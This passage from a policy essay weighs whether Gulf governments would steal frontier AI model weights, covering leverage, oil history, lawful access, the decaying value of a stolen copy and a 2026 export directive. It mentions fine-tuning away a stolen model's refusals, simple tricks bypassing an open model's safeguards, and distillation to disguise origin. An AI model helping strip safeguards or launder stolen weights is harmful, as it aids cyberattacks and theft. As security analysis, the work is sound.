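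Several writers expect something similar in AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions, and that the cost of moving would make that leverage hard to undo. The Carnegie Endowment paper says a country with even a few percent of the world's AI infrastructure could do real damage if it could credibly threaten to switch it off. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* (2025) lists freezing payments, returning to Chinese suppliers and trying to seize the chips among Gulf states' possible moves.

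American investment in Abu Dhabi could make theft safer for the UAE. Companies with billions of dollars there would lose business if Washington punished the UAE harshly, and they would no doubt tell Congress so. The investment could also make theft unnecessary, because a government with enough leverage could ask for a private copy of a model in exchange for the next building permit, or use local law to compel disclosure. Brookings notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies hand over data or change how they operate.

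So far the Gulf has little leverage of this kind. In July 2026 Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline after the Iranian attacks in March, and American AI development had continued. Those were ordinary cloud sites. A campus with gigawatts of AI chips would be harder to do without, but most of that campus has not been built yet.

Data centres also wear out faster than mines. IT equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost, and operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to Carnegie's *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). CSIS estimated that the chips for one gigawatt cost $20 billion to $24 billion, so keeping a gigawatt up to date would mean buying roughly $3 billion to $8 billion of American chips a year for as long as the site ran. This gives American suppliers leverage that an oil company did not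 have over a government that seized wells it had already drilled.

For this reason, *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) called the threat to refuse future export licences Washington's strongest tool. The July rule weakened that threat for Emirati agencies. The need for replacements also protects the weights much less well than it protects the large campus, because a ministry that only wanted to give a stolen model to a few dozen analysts could manage for years on hardware that a cloud company would have thrown out.

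In Vernon's cases, the foreign company's money was stuck in the host country, but at Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns both the building and the chips, so much of the stranded money would be Emirati. The obsolescing bargain fits Amazon's planned AI Zone in Saudi Arabia better, because an American company is supposed to run the cloud itself there.

### What the oil takeovers suggest

The Gulf states have faced Vernon's bargain before and handled it with some care. Iran had nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951 and met a boycott, then a coup backed by Britain and the United States. Saudi Arabia moved more slowly. In 1973 it bought a quarter of Aramco, which four American oil companies then owned. It raised its share to 60 percent in 1974 and had paid for the rest by 1980. The American companies stayed on to provide services and buy the oil. Abu Dhabi took 60 percent of its main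 onshore concession in 1974 and left foreign companies with the other 40 percent for decades.

When Gulf governments gained power over the oil companies, they used it openly. They negotiated, paid compensation, and kept the foreigners whose skills and markets they needed. Secretly copying a model would break with this habit. It would also be a worse deal, because the oil companies kept helping after they lost ownership, while an AI developer that discovered a theft would probably leave.

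Saudi Arabia relied on American weapons and technicians in October 1973, but it still stopped selling oil to the United States because of American support for Israel. Aramco, still mostly American-owned, carried out the embargo. Within a few months of the embargo's end, the two governments had set up a joint commission for economic cooperation. A Gulf ruler could conclude that the United States forgives a great deal. But American AI developers do not need Gulf data centres nearly as much as the American economy needed Saudi oil, which it could not quickly replace.

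### Decisions made by a few people

The argument that dependence deters theft assumes that someone weighs the gains against the risk to defence, chips and investment. In a large bureaucracy, the foreign ministry might object to an intelligence agency's plan, and the finance ministry might ask what it would cost. In the Gulf monarchies, a handful of relatives can make the decision themselves. When Patel and Aschenbrenner discussed how much money the region could commit, Aschenbrenner remarked that there was "no Microsoft board", only the dictator. He was talking about investment, but a small circle can take other risks just as quickly.

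Leaders can also share a mistaken or unusual view of what a frontier model is worth. A foreign official told CSIS researchers that Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42, believed AI would soon be able to do any job a person can do, and that this would transform national security. This account is second-hand, and he has not said so in public. But if he does believe it, he would value a frontier model far above its commercial worth, and he might accept a far higher risk to get one.

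The blockade of Qatar is the best-known case of Gulf rulers risking relations with the United States. On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it. They issued 13 demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera and of a Turkish military base. Qatar hosted the largest American air base in the region, so the crisis put US partners and US forces on both sides of a closed border. Turkey sent Qatar troops and food, and Iran opened its airspace. The blockade ended in January 2021 without Qatar having met the main demands.

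The blockade's planners misjudged Qatar badly, but it is less clear whether they ignored the United States. President Trump had visited Riyadh two weeks before the blockade began, and he praised it on Twitter the day after, while his secretary of state tried to ease it. The rulers may have weighed the American reaction carefully and decided that only the president's mattered. That would be a bad sign for deterrence, because it suggests that a ruler who felt sure of the White House could discount threats from Congress or the Commerce Department. Still, a ruler can hint at plans to put pressure on a neighbour and gauge the president's reaction, which he could not do with a plan to steal from OpenAI.

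Four governments announced the blockade, so it is not evidence of what a security service would do alone. There is also reason to doubt claims that agents acted alone. Saudi officials blamed the 2018 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi on a team that had exceeded its orders, but American intelligence concluded that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill him.

Concentrating power in a small circle makes theft less likely in one respect. An ordinary spy chief gets the credit for stolen secrets, while other departments suffer if relations collapse. Sheikh Tahnoun would suffer himself, because he chairs the company that needs the chips. Saudi Arabia is similar, since the crown prince dominates the security services and also chairs Humain. Either man has good reasons to forbid a theft, but his subordinates might not consult him.

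A junior officer might steal the weights without asking the ruler. Copying them and locking the drive in a safe would take only a few people, while using the model across a government would involve many who knew where it came from. Intelligence services often collect things before anyone has decided what to do with them, and the officer could tell himself that he was only keeping an option open. The ruler might then learn of the theft afterwards and have to choose between destroying the copy, keeping it quietly or confessing to Washington.

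## The case that Gulf governments have no need to steal

A Gulf government may have little desire for a stolen model, because it can already buy, own shares in, download or build most of what it hopes to get from AI. If so, even a theft that was sure to stay secret might not be worth the trouble. The arguments about dependence assume that the government would want the model. Published work on these lawful routes does not discuss theft, so this argument is reconstructed from what Gulf governments want and how they already get it.

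### What the rulers want

The Gulf states' first reason for wanting AI is economic. Their oil revenue and the influence it brings are already starting to shrink, and Soliman describes AI as the Gulf's hedge against that. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to provide 12 percent of its GDP by the end of the decade and that the UAE wants 40 percent by 2031. Both targets look very ambitious, and a stolen model would do little to help meet either. A company could not openly sell services built on it, because a customer, an employee or the original developer might recognise it. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, though the company has named no overseas customers, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. That business would need models it could show to foreign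 buyers and their lawyers.

Public services have the same problem. In April 2026 the UAE government set a goal of using agentic AI (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. Thousands of officials and contractors would work with those models every day, so a licensed model would suit the purpose better than one that had to be kept secret.

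A Gulf state would not steal a model to save on fees either. Mubadala alone put $12.9 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of the region's AI strategies. The remaining motive is military and intelligence work, which lawful access does not fully cover.

### Shares in the American laboratories

Gulf investors own parts of three of the leading American AI developers. The largest of these investors is MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoun chairs. It closed its first fund at $49 billion in July 2026, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026). The table draws on that article, Hancock's article, funding announcements by OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026), and a report by the business news service EnterpriseAM.

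| Investor | Developer | Known investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Invested at a $300 billion valuation; co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026 |
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026; joined a $65 billion round in May |
| MGX | xAI | Joined its last round before the merger with SpaceX |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $3 billion in February 2026, since converted into SpaceX shares |
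| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined a $13 billion round in 2025 |
| Qatar Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia), Oman Investment Authority | xAI | Joined a round in December 2024 |

Funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a new OpenAI funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

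A shareholder gets a claim on profits, and sometimes early news of the company's plans, but no copy of the weights. Gulf investors' stakes are also small. Anthropic's entire May round bought less than 7 percent of the company, and MGX was one of more than two dozen named investors. In a 2025 memo reported in WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" that would give Gulf investors no leverage. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* called the memo a major reversal because Amodei had turned down Saudi money a year earlier on national security grounds.

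Still, the shares give Abu Dhabi a reason not to steal. If a careless Emirati agency let a rival get hold of OpenAI's weights, MGX's stake would lose value. Unlike an ordinary sovereign fund, MGX also manages money for outside investors, including some in North America, Asia and Europe, and it hopes to manage more than $100 billion in the long run. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's MGX secures $50B for AI investments* treats the fund's size as a sign of Abu Dhabi's credibility as an investor. MGX's chairman also runs the security services, and few pension funds would invest with MGX if those services had stolen from one of its companies.

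### Buying the use of a model

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, including agreements with the emirate's government and ADNOC. Under another, Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments and assess risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. G42's subsidiary Inception42 also signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE.

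ADNOC's contract shows how much a customer can get without owning the model. The company wants AI agents to draft a complete development plan for an oil or gas field in hours, which now takes months, and later to track supply, demand and prices before the crude leaves the ground. The deal also covers cybersecurity, through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue, according to *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The programme's name suggests defensive work, since security professionals call defenders the blue team.

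Saudi Arabia has similar options. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced plans to use xAI's Grok models across the kingdom.

A customer has less control over a model than an owner does. OpenAI can close a customer's account, and Washington can order a developer to switch a model off, as happened to Anthropic's two most capable models in June 2026, according to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*. A customer must also follow the provider's rules, and OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid malicious cyber activity and require the company's approval for national security and intelligence work.

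The third weakness is exposure. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that a ministry's questions to a model reveal which contingencies the state is preparing for, and an oil company's reveal its production forecasts and hedging. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can demand records of these questions from American companies even if the servers are in Abu Dhabi. No Gulf government has publicly named this as a risk. Perhaps they think it adds little to what Washington already knows about them, but an intelligence agency would mind much more than a food safety agency.

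Google offers a version of its Gemini models that runs on a customer's premises with no outside connection, and France's agreement with Mistral for its armed forces requires all the work to run on computers under French control. A Gulf government could ask for similar terms, which would give it privacy, and probably more protection against a sudden cut-off, without stealing anything. An American company might need its government's permission to agree, and would no doubt try to keep the weights encrypted.

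Running models in the UAE gives the government less reason to steal them but also makes their weights easier to reach. ADNOC's system will run on computing infrastructure that G42 provides in the UAE. If OpenAI's models run there too, as the arrangement suggests, G42 will supply the machines that hold the weights.

### Building and downloading models

A government can avoid foreign suppliers' rules by running an open-weight model on its own chips, where no supplier can switch it off or read the questions. Even a Saudi ministry without chips can come close to this, because a local company, OmniOps, opened a service in November 2026 that runs such models on computers inside the kingdom. Customers can bring their own models and rent GPUs that nobody else uses, according to Wamda's *OmniOps unveils Bunyan Inference Hub to simplify AI deployment in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

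The Gulf states also make their own models. The best known recent one is K2 Think, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi developed with G42 and Cerebras. For the first version, in September 2025, the developers took Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further to reason step by step. *K2-Think* (2025) explains that they chose it partly because it was small enough to experiment with quickly, and partly because Alibaba had not already tuned it for reasoning, so any improvement would be their own work. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that the model's training data overlapped with some of the test problems, which inflated its scores.

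The second version, released in January 2026, no longer depends on Alibaba. It has 70 billion weights and builds on MBZUAI's own base model, K2-V2, which MBZUAI (2026) calls "frontier-class". But the chart in MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) compares it with small and medium-sized open models, which suggests that MBZUAI does not think it has caught up with OpenAI. Qatar's Fanar project aims more narrowly to build models that handle Arabic well and do not carry American or Chinese assumptions about society into schools and public offices. A stolen American model would work against that aim because it would carry American assumptions.

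G42 also supports open models made elsewhere. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started, and Xiao said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). This makes sense for a country that cannot easily train such models itself. Each better open release makes a stolen copy less valuable, at no risk to the UAE.

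For now, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and models built in the Gulf trail further. The capability a thief would gain is mostly the gap between the best open-weight and closed models.

The gap would matter more to a government that was trying to lead the field. In September 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open models, with 180 billion weights. K2 Think V2 is less than half that size. Size is a poor measure of ability, because developers have learned to do more with fewer weights, but leading developers elsewhere went on to build much larger models and Abu Dhabi did not. Its most prominent projects of 2026 apply other developers' models in the civil service, oil and investment. Demand in the Gulf therefore seems to have moved from training frontier models towards applying them. This impression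 is based on announcements, though. Outsiders don't know how Gulf companies divide their chips between training and applying models, and a campus of several gigawatts could be used for either.

### What only a private copy would do

A few uses require a near-frontier model that runs where no American company can monitor or refuse them, so neither a contract nor an open model would be good enough.

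Breaking into other countries' computers is the clearest case in which stolen weights would offer something that bought access does not. An attacker may need to find a flaw that the defender's own tools have missed, so a model that is a few months behind can find nothing. American providers sell help with defence, but a customer who used the same model to attack a neighbour's ministry would break the rules and leave a record with the developer, which a stolen copy would not. The stolen model might still refuse at first, because developers train models to turn down such requests, but someone who holds the weights can usually remove those refusals with further training.

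Surveillance is a weaker reason for theft than it sounds. Face and number-plate recognition use specialised models, which Gulf police forces can buy from many suppliers. Large language models are more useful for reading intercepted messages, translating dialects and summarising what an agency knows about a person, and open-weight models already do much of this well enough. A frontier model would make fewer mistakes, and an agency reading a million messages a day would notice the difference, but errors have stopped few security services from using surveillance tools.

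Supplier refusals do matter to these agencies, however. In 2021 an English court found that agents acting for Dubai's ruler, the emirate or the UAE had used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli firm NSO, to hack the phones of the ruler's former wife and her lawyers. He denied it. According to her lawyers, NSO had by then ended its contract with the UAE. An agency that has lost a tool because of how it used it might prefer a replacement that no supplier can withdraw.

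The last use for stolen weights is as a reserve in case a crisis with Washington cuts off access to American models. Most of a government could manage on open models, though permits would take longer and ADNOC's planners might go back to waiting months for a field plan. The armed forces would lose more. The US military used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments during its strikes on Iran in 2026, so Gulf generals have seen what a frontier model can do in a nearby war. But a dispute serious enough to end their access to frontier models would probably also end their supply of American interceptors, which they need more.

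### How much each government would care

The UAE has the best lawful access in the region, but it also has the most to gain from the uses that lawful access excludes. It has run hacking operations through DarkMatter and has its own skilled engineers and chips. Its economy minister, Abdulla bin Touq Al Marri, says in Inside Telecom's *Complete AI Sovereignty Remains Out of Reach for Gulf Countries* that a state must spend on AI as it does on defence and cyber. The argument that theft is unnecessary therefore fits most of the Emirati government very well, but not the intelligence agencies that would carry out a theft.

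Saudi Arabia has fewer engineers than Abu Dhabi who could use a stolen model, and it can still turn to Chinese AI for surveillance, an option Abu Dhabi gave up. Huawei's continuing role in the 5G network of STC, the kingdom's main telecoms company, keeps that option open. But Riyadh has gone after an American technology company's secrets before. American prosecutors say that in 2014 and 2015 Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees, one of whom looked up private data from thousands of accounts, some belonging to critics of the government. Twitter would not have sold that information. The case fits the idea that Gulf governments steal what they cannot buy, and it suggests that Saudi Arabia might try to steal a model if an AI company refused to provide it.

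Qatar probably has the least reason to steal. It wants good Arabic models and a return on its investments. It would also have to steal most frontier weights from abroad, because American companies have announced no site there on the scale of Abu Dhabi's.

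## What stolen weights would be worth, and for how long

A stolen model's value to a government depends on how much better it is than the best model the government could get legally, and on how long that lead lasts. If a ministry already rents an equally good model, a stolen copy is worth nothing to it, even if the original cost a billion dollars to train.

The lawful alternative to a stolen model depends on the use. Most of a Gulf government could use the newest system an American company will sell, so a stolen copy would at best match that system on the day of the theft and fall behind at the next release. For an intelligence officer who wants to break into a neighbouring country's computers, the alternative is the best open-weight model. As long as American companies keep selling to the Gulf, nearly all the value of a theft comes from uses like this kind of hacking, and that value lasts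 until open models catch up with the stolen copy.

### How far behind open models are

At the start of December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind closed models on public sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found these lags by looking up when a closed model on public sale had first reached each open model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale.

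Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is free to download, has very probably overtaken the model that the UAE government could most easily reach. The newest family OpenAI offers to run on Emirati GPUs is GPT-5.6, which it was already rolling out at the start of July. On Raschka's index, no closed model on public sale matched Kimi K3.1 Pro until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did at the start of September.

The index may overstate how capable open models are. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a score without making the model much more useful. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI also tried several models on 11 tasks from its own work, and that the open ones struggled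 even on well-defined tasks. GPT-5.6 may still do better office work than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a government can rent GPT-5.6 for that rather than steal its weights.

### Hacking, where a few months count

The British and American governments both test how well AI models can hack. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. Kimi K3 is the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

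The table gives the main results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, including credit for partial progress, against 24 percent for the previous best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker takes it over in 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete.

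| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws it could use to run its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

An attacker can make up some of the difference by trying again. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65 percent of the time. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and a real company might notice the failed attempts before one succeeds. Trying again may not help at all with the browser flaws, where Kimi K3 never got to the end.

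The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to see the most the models could do. Those safeguards are software that the developer runs around the model, so a thief who copied only the weights would not have them. The right-hand column therefore describes a stolen copy better than it describes the product a customer can buy.

Open models improved quickly after that test. In August Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

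*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. It found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has a reason to stress the danger. The security firm Irregular was more measured. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

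Mantell and Stewart reported in October that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mythos Preview scored just above that, at 165, in April. This puts the best open model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, about twice its lag in general ability.

A free model can already do a good deal of harm. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It found the flaws by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. A stolen frontier model's biggest advantage over a free one would probably be in attacking flaws that nobody has found, which intelligence services value most.

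### How an advantage shrinks

Suppose an Emirati agency had stolen OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. The model was tied for first on Epoch AI's hacking index with 171 points, 11 more than the open model GLM-5.3. The top score among closed models had risen about two points a month since March, when it was 157. If open models improved at the same pace, they would catch up with the stolen copy in about five and a half months.

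The total gain is the lead added up over its life. If the lead starts at g points and shrinks by r points a month, it lasts g/r months, and the total is the area of a triangle:

total gain = g² / 2r.

With g = 11 and r = 2, that comes to about 30 point-months. If an agency took two months to get the copy running and train away its refusals, the agency's lead would start at 7 points and the total would fall to about 12 point-months, a loss of 60 percent of the benefit before its first operation.

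The value of a theft grows with the square of the model's lead, which is useful for Washington. A model 5 points ahead of the open ones yields about 6 point-months, a fifth as much as a model 11 points ahead, because its lead is both smaller and shorter. Keeping Gulf sites a generation behind the best models, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed for Emirati companies, therefore reduces the value of a theft far more than it reduces the quality of the service. Training a frontier model in the Gulf would increase the value of a theft, because the weights could be stolen before release. A thief who copied GPT-6 Astra three months before its release would have started about 17 points ahead and gained more than twice as much as with an 11-point lead.

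The scores are only a rough guide. Some are based on a few tests, a difference in points can't be translated into money or secrets, and open models improve in jumps when a new one comes out. The speed at which open models catch up may also change. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they lagged by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

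Secrets stolen with the model's help can also stay valuable after the model is outdated. If the agency used its first useful month with the model to get into a foreign ministry's network, it might stay there for years. A flaw that defenders don't know about remains useful until somebody fixes it. But defenders have the same frontier models, often earlier. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Many of the flaws a thief hoped to use might therefore be fixed before he got his copy.

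### How fast the frontier moves

A stolen model also falls behind as its developer releases newer ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold a year, or by half roughly every four and a half months.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. G42 could do that many in about a month with the 35,000 Blackwell chips that Washington approved for it in November 2025, if each chip managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, around 40 percent of its rated speed.

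The final training run is only part of the cost, because a laboratory first does many experiments to learn what works. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Even so, the calculation suggests that Abu Dhabi lacks methods and experienced people more than it lacks chips for one large run. Weights reveal little about the methods used to produce them, so a government that stole a model would still not know how to produce the next one.

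Progress may now be even faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the evaluation group METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

If that continues, a stolen copy will fall behind OpenAI's current products sooner. Its lead over open models is harder to predict. That lead will vanish as quickly as before if Chinese developers keep pace. Otherwise, the copy will stay ahead of any model a government can download, even as it falls further behind the products on sale in Abu Dhabi.

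### What a thief cannot do with a copy

The first constraint on the value of stolen weights is the hardware needed to run them. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, needs ten chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each just to load, while GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion, needs two. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their models. Serving many people takes far more chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers.

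This limit would hardly affect a small hacking unit. UK AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt on the simulated network with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the developer's ordinary prices. A hundred such attempts would cost about $8,500, which is trivial for an intelligence service.

Updates are a bigger problem. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro in under four months, and anyone who used the old weights could download the new ones. A thief has to steal each new version, risking exposure each time, and can't ask the developer for help when the model runs slowly or gives strange answers. Abu Dhabi has researchers who could help, especially at MBZUAI, but each of them would have to keep the secret. G42 also couldn't openly sell services built on the model.

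Distillation is a partial way around these limits. The thief has the stolen model answer a very large number of questions, then trains an open model on the answers. The open model picks up some of the stolen model's skill, and the thief can present it as his own work. He can repeat this with the next open release, so part of the value survives after the stolen copy is out of date. A paying customer could try this too, but the developer would see an unusual volume of questions and could close the account, whereas nobody outside would see a thief doing it with stolen weights.

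Distillation might tempt an Emirati laboratory more than it would a spy agency, because it would help with the public goal of building good national models. It would also risk an especially embarrassing discovery, because American researchers could show that a model the government had proudly released gave answers suspiciously like OpenAI's.

### Models that help to build better models

A stolen copy could stay valuable for much longer if it could do the work of an AI research team, because the thief would still have its discoveries after the model itself was obsolete. This might be the strongest reason to steal weights for a government with plenty of chips and too few experts, which roughly describes the UAE.

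Today's models are not yet good enough for that. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, the leading closed models did best at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. None reliably met Epoch's standards. The tasks came from a research institute rather than a laboratory that trains frontier models, but designing experiments and interpreting results matter in both.

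For now, a thief would get a model that is very good at programming, which he could pay to use legally. However, OpenAI's terms have long forbidden customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. That restriction would apply to a ministry that wanted to build a national rival to GPT-6, but the ministry could pay to use GPT-6 for nearly everything else.

The calculation could change quickly. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress through 2030 might slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. If it accelerates, a copy stolen at the right moment could let Abu Dhabi start its own chain of AI-driven improvements, which is close to what Aschenbrenner feared.

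The copy would still not put the UAE in the lead. Automated researchers need chips for their experiments. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. An American laboratory with the same model and many more chips would improve faster. The theft might still seem worthwhile to a ruler who only feared being left with nothing, since even slow improvement on his own chips would be better than waiting for somebody else's permission.

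Timing is a problem for the American safeguards. A theft is worth most just as a model becomes able to do research, but outsiders may not know when that happens because developers use their strongest models internally before selling them. A host government could find out only if it had unusually good sources or if the developer ran such a model in the Gulf.

### The directive of June 2026

A copy also gains value if the lawful supply stops. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could stop the supply in an evening.

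On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an order covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable public model and, if Raschka's dates are right, had been on sale for three days. Mythos 5 was a more specialised model for approved institutions. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that an export needs a licence without publishing a general rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence to export or re-export either model, transfer it within a foreign country, or give any foreign person access to it, wherever they were.

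The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws. It said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

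In a second letter, on 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

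Gulf customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Their number is not public, and no public evidence shows that the withdrawal disrupted a Gulf government's work. The order did not single out the region, and Washington let Emirati agencies buy AI chips without a licence ten days after lifting it. An official in Abu Dhabi could reasonably see the episode as a dispute between the administration and one company.

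But he could also see three weaknesses in his position. Having the model in the UAE would not have protected him, because the order covered transfers within a country. Nor would good relations, because the order at first made no exception for allies. And OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 family now runs in the UAE, was under pressure too. Washington also asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

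Woodward and Rogoyski add that an executive order the same month created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. They also write that other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems, and they expect Washington to use the power again. France's president warned at the time that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

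### A copy kept in reserve

A stolen copy of Fable 5 would have kept working through those 18 days, but it would have been worth very little because Anthropic's older models, OpenAI's models and the open ones were all still available. Stolen weights would be useful as insurance only in a much worse crisis, in which the United States cut a Gulf government off from every American model for months or years.

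In that crisis, the best lawful alternative for every use would be an open model, so even the permit office and ADNOC's planners would benefit from the stolen copy. But its lead over open models would be short. Suppose a ruler thinks that a complete cut-off, if it ever comes, is equally likely in any month of the next five years. If the copy had a six-month lead, the cut-off would have a one-in-ten chance of coming while the copy was still ahead. After six months the copy would be no better than a free download, so he would have to steal again every few months to stay insured.

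This weakens the insurance motive considerably, but it depends on others continuing to release good models openly. The best open models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict later ones, for example if someone used them to attack Chinese interests. A government could keep the versions it had already downloaded but would need another source for new ones. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model trails the frontier by about twice as long as the best Chinese one. If a lead shrinks at a steady pace, one that lasts twice as long is worth about four times as much, so stealing American weights could become much more attractive if China stopped publishing its own.

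## Whether a theft would be noticed and traced

A government that wants an up-to-date copy of a frontier model has to steal again every few months, and each theft gives the defenders another chance to catch it. If they noticed one theft in five, and the government stole twice a year for five years, the chance that all ten thefts went unnoticed would be about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). The one-in-five rate is hypothetical, since no measured detection rate exists for thefts of model weights. Known cases alone could not provide one because they leave out the thefts that nobody noticed.

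OpenAI might discover that a copy of its weights had left a building in Abu Dhabi but not know who took it. American intelligence might then conclude that an Emirati agency was responsible, but have no proof it could publish without exposing an informant. A theft could stay hidden from the company, from the public or from neither, and these outcomes are not equally likely.

### What a company could notice

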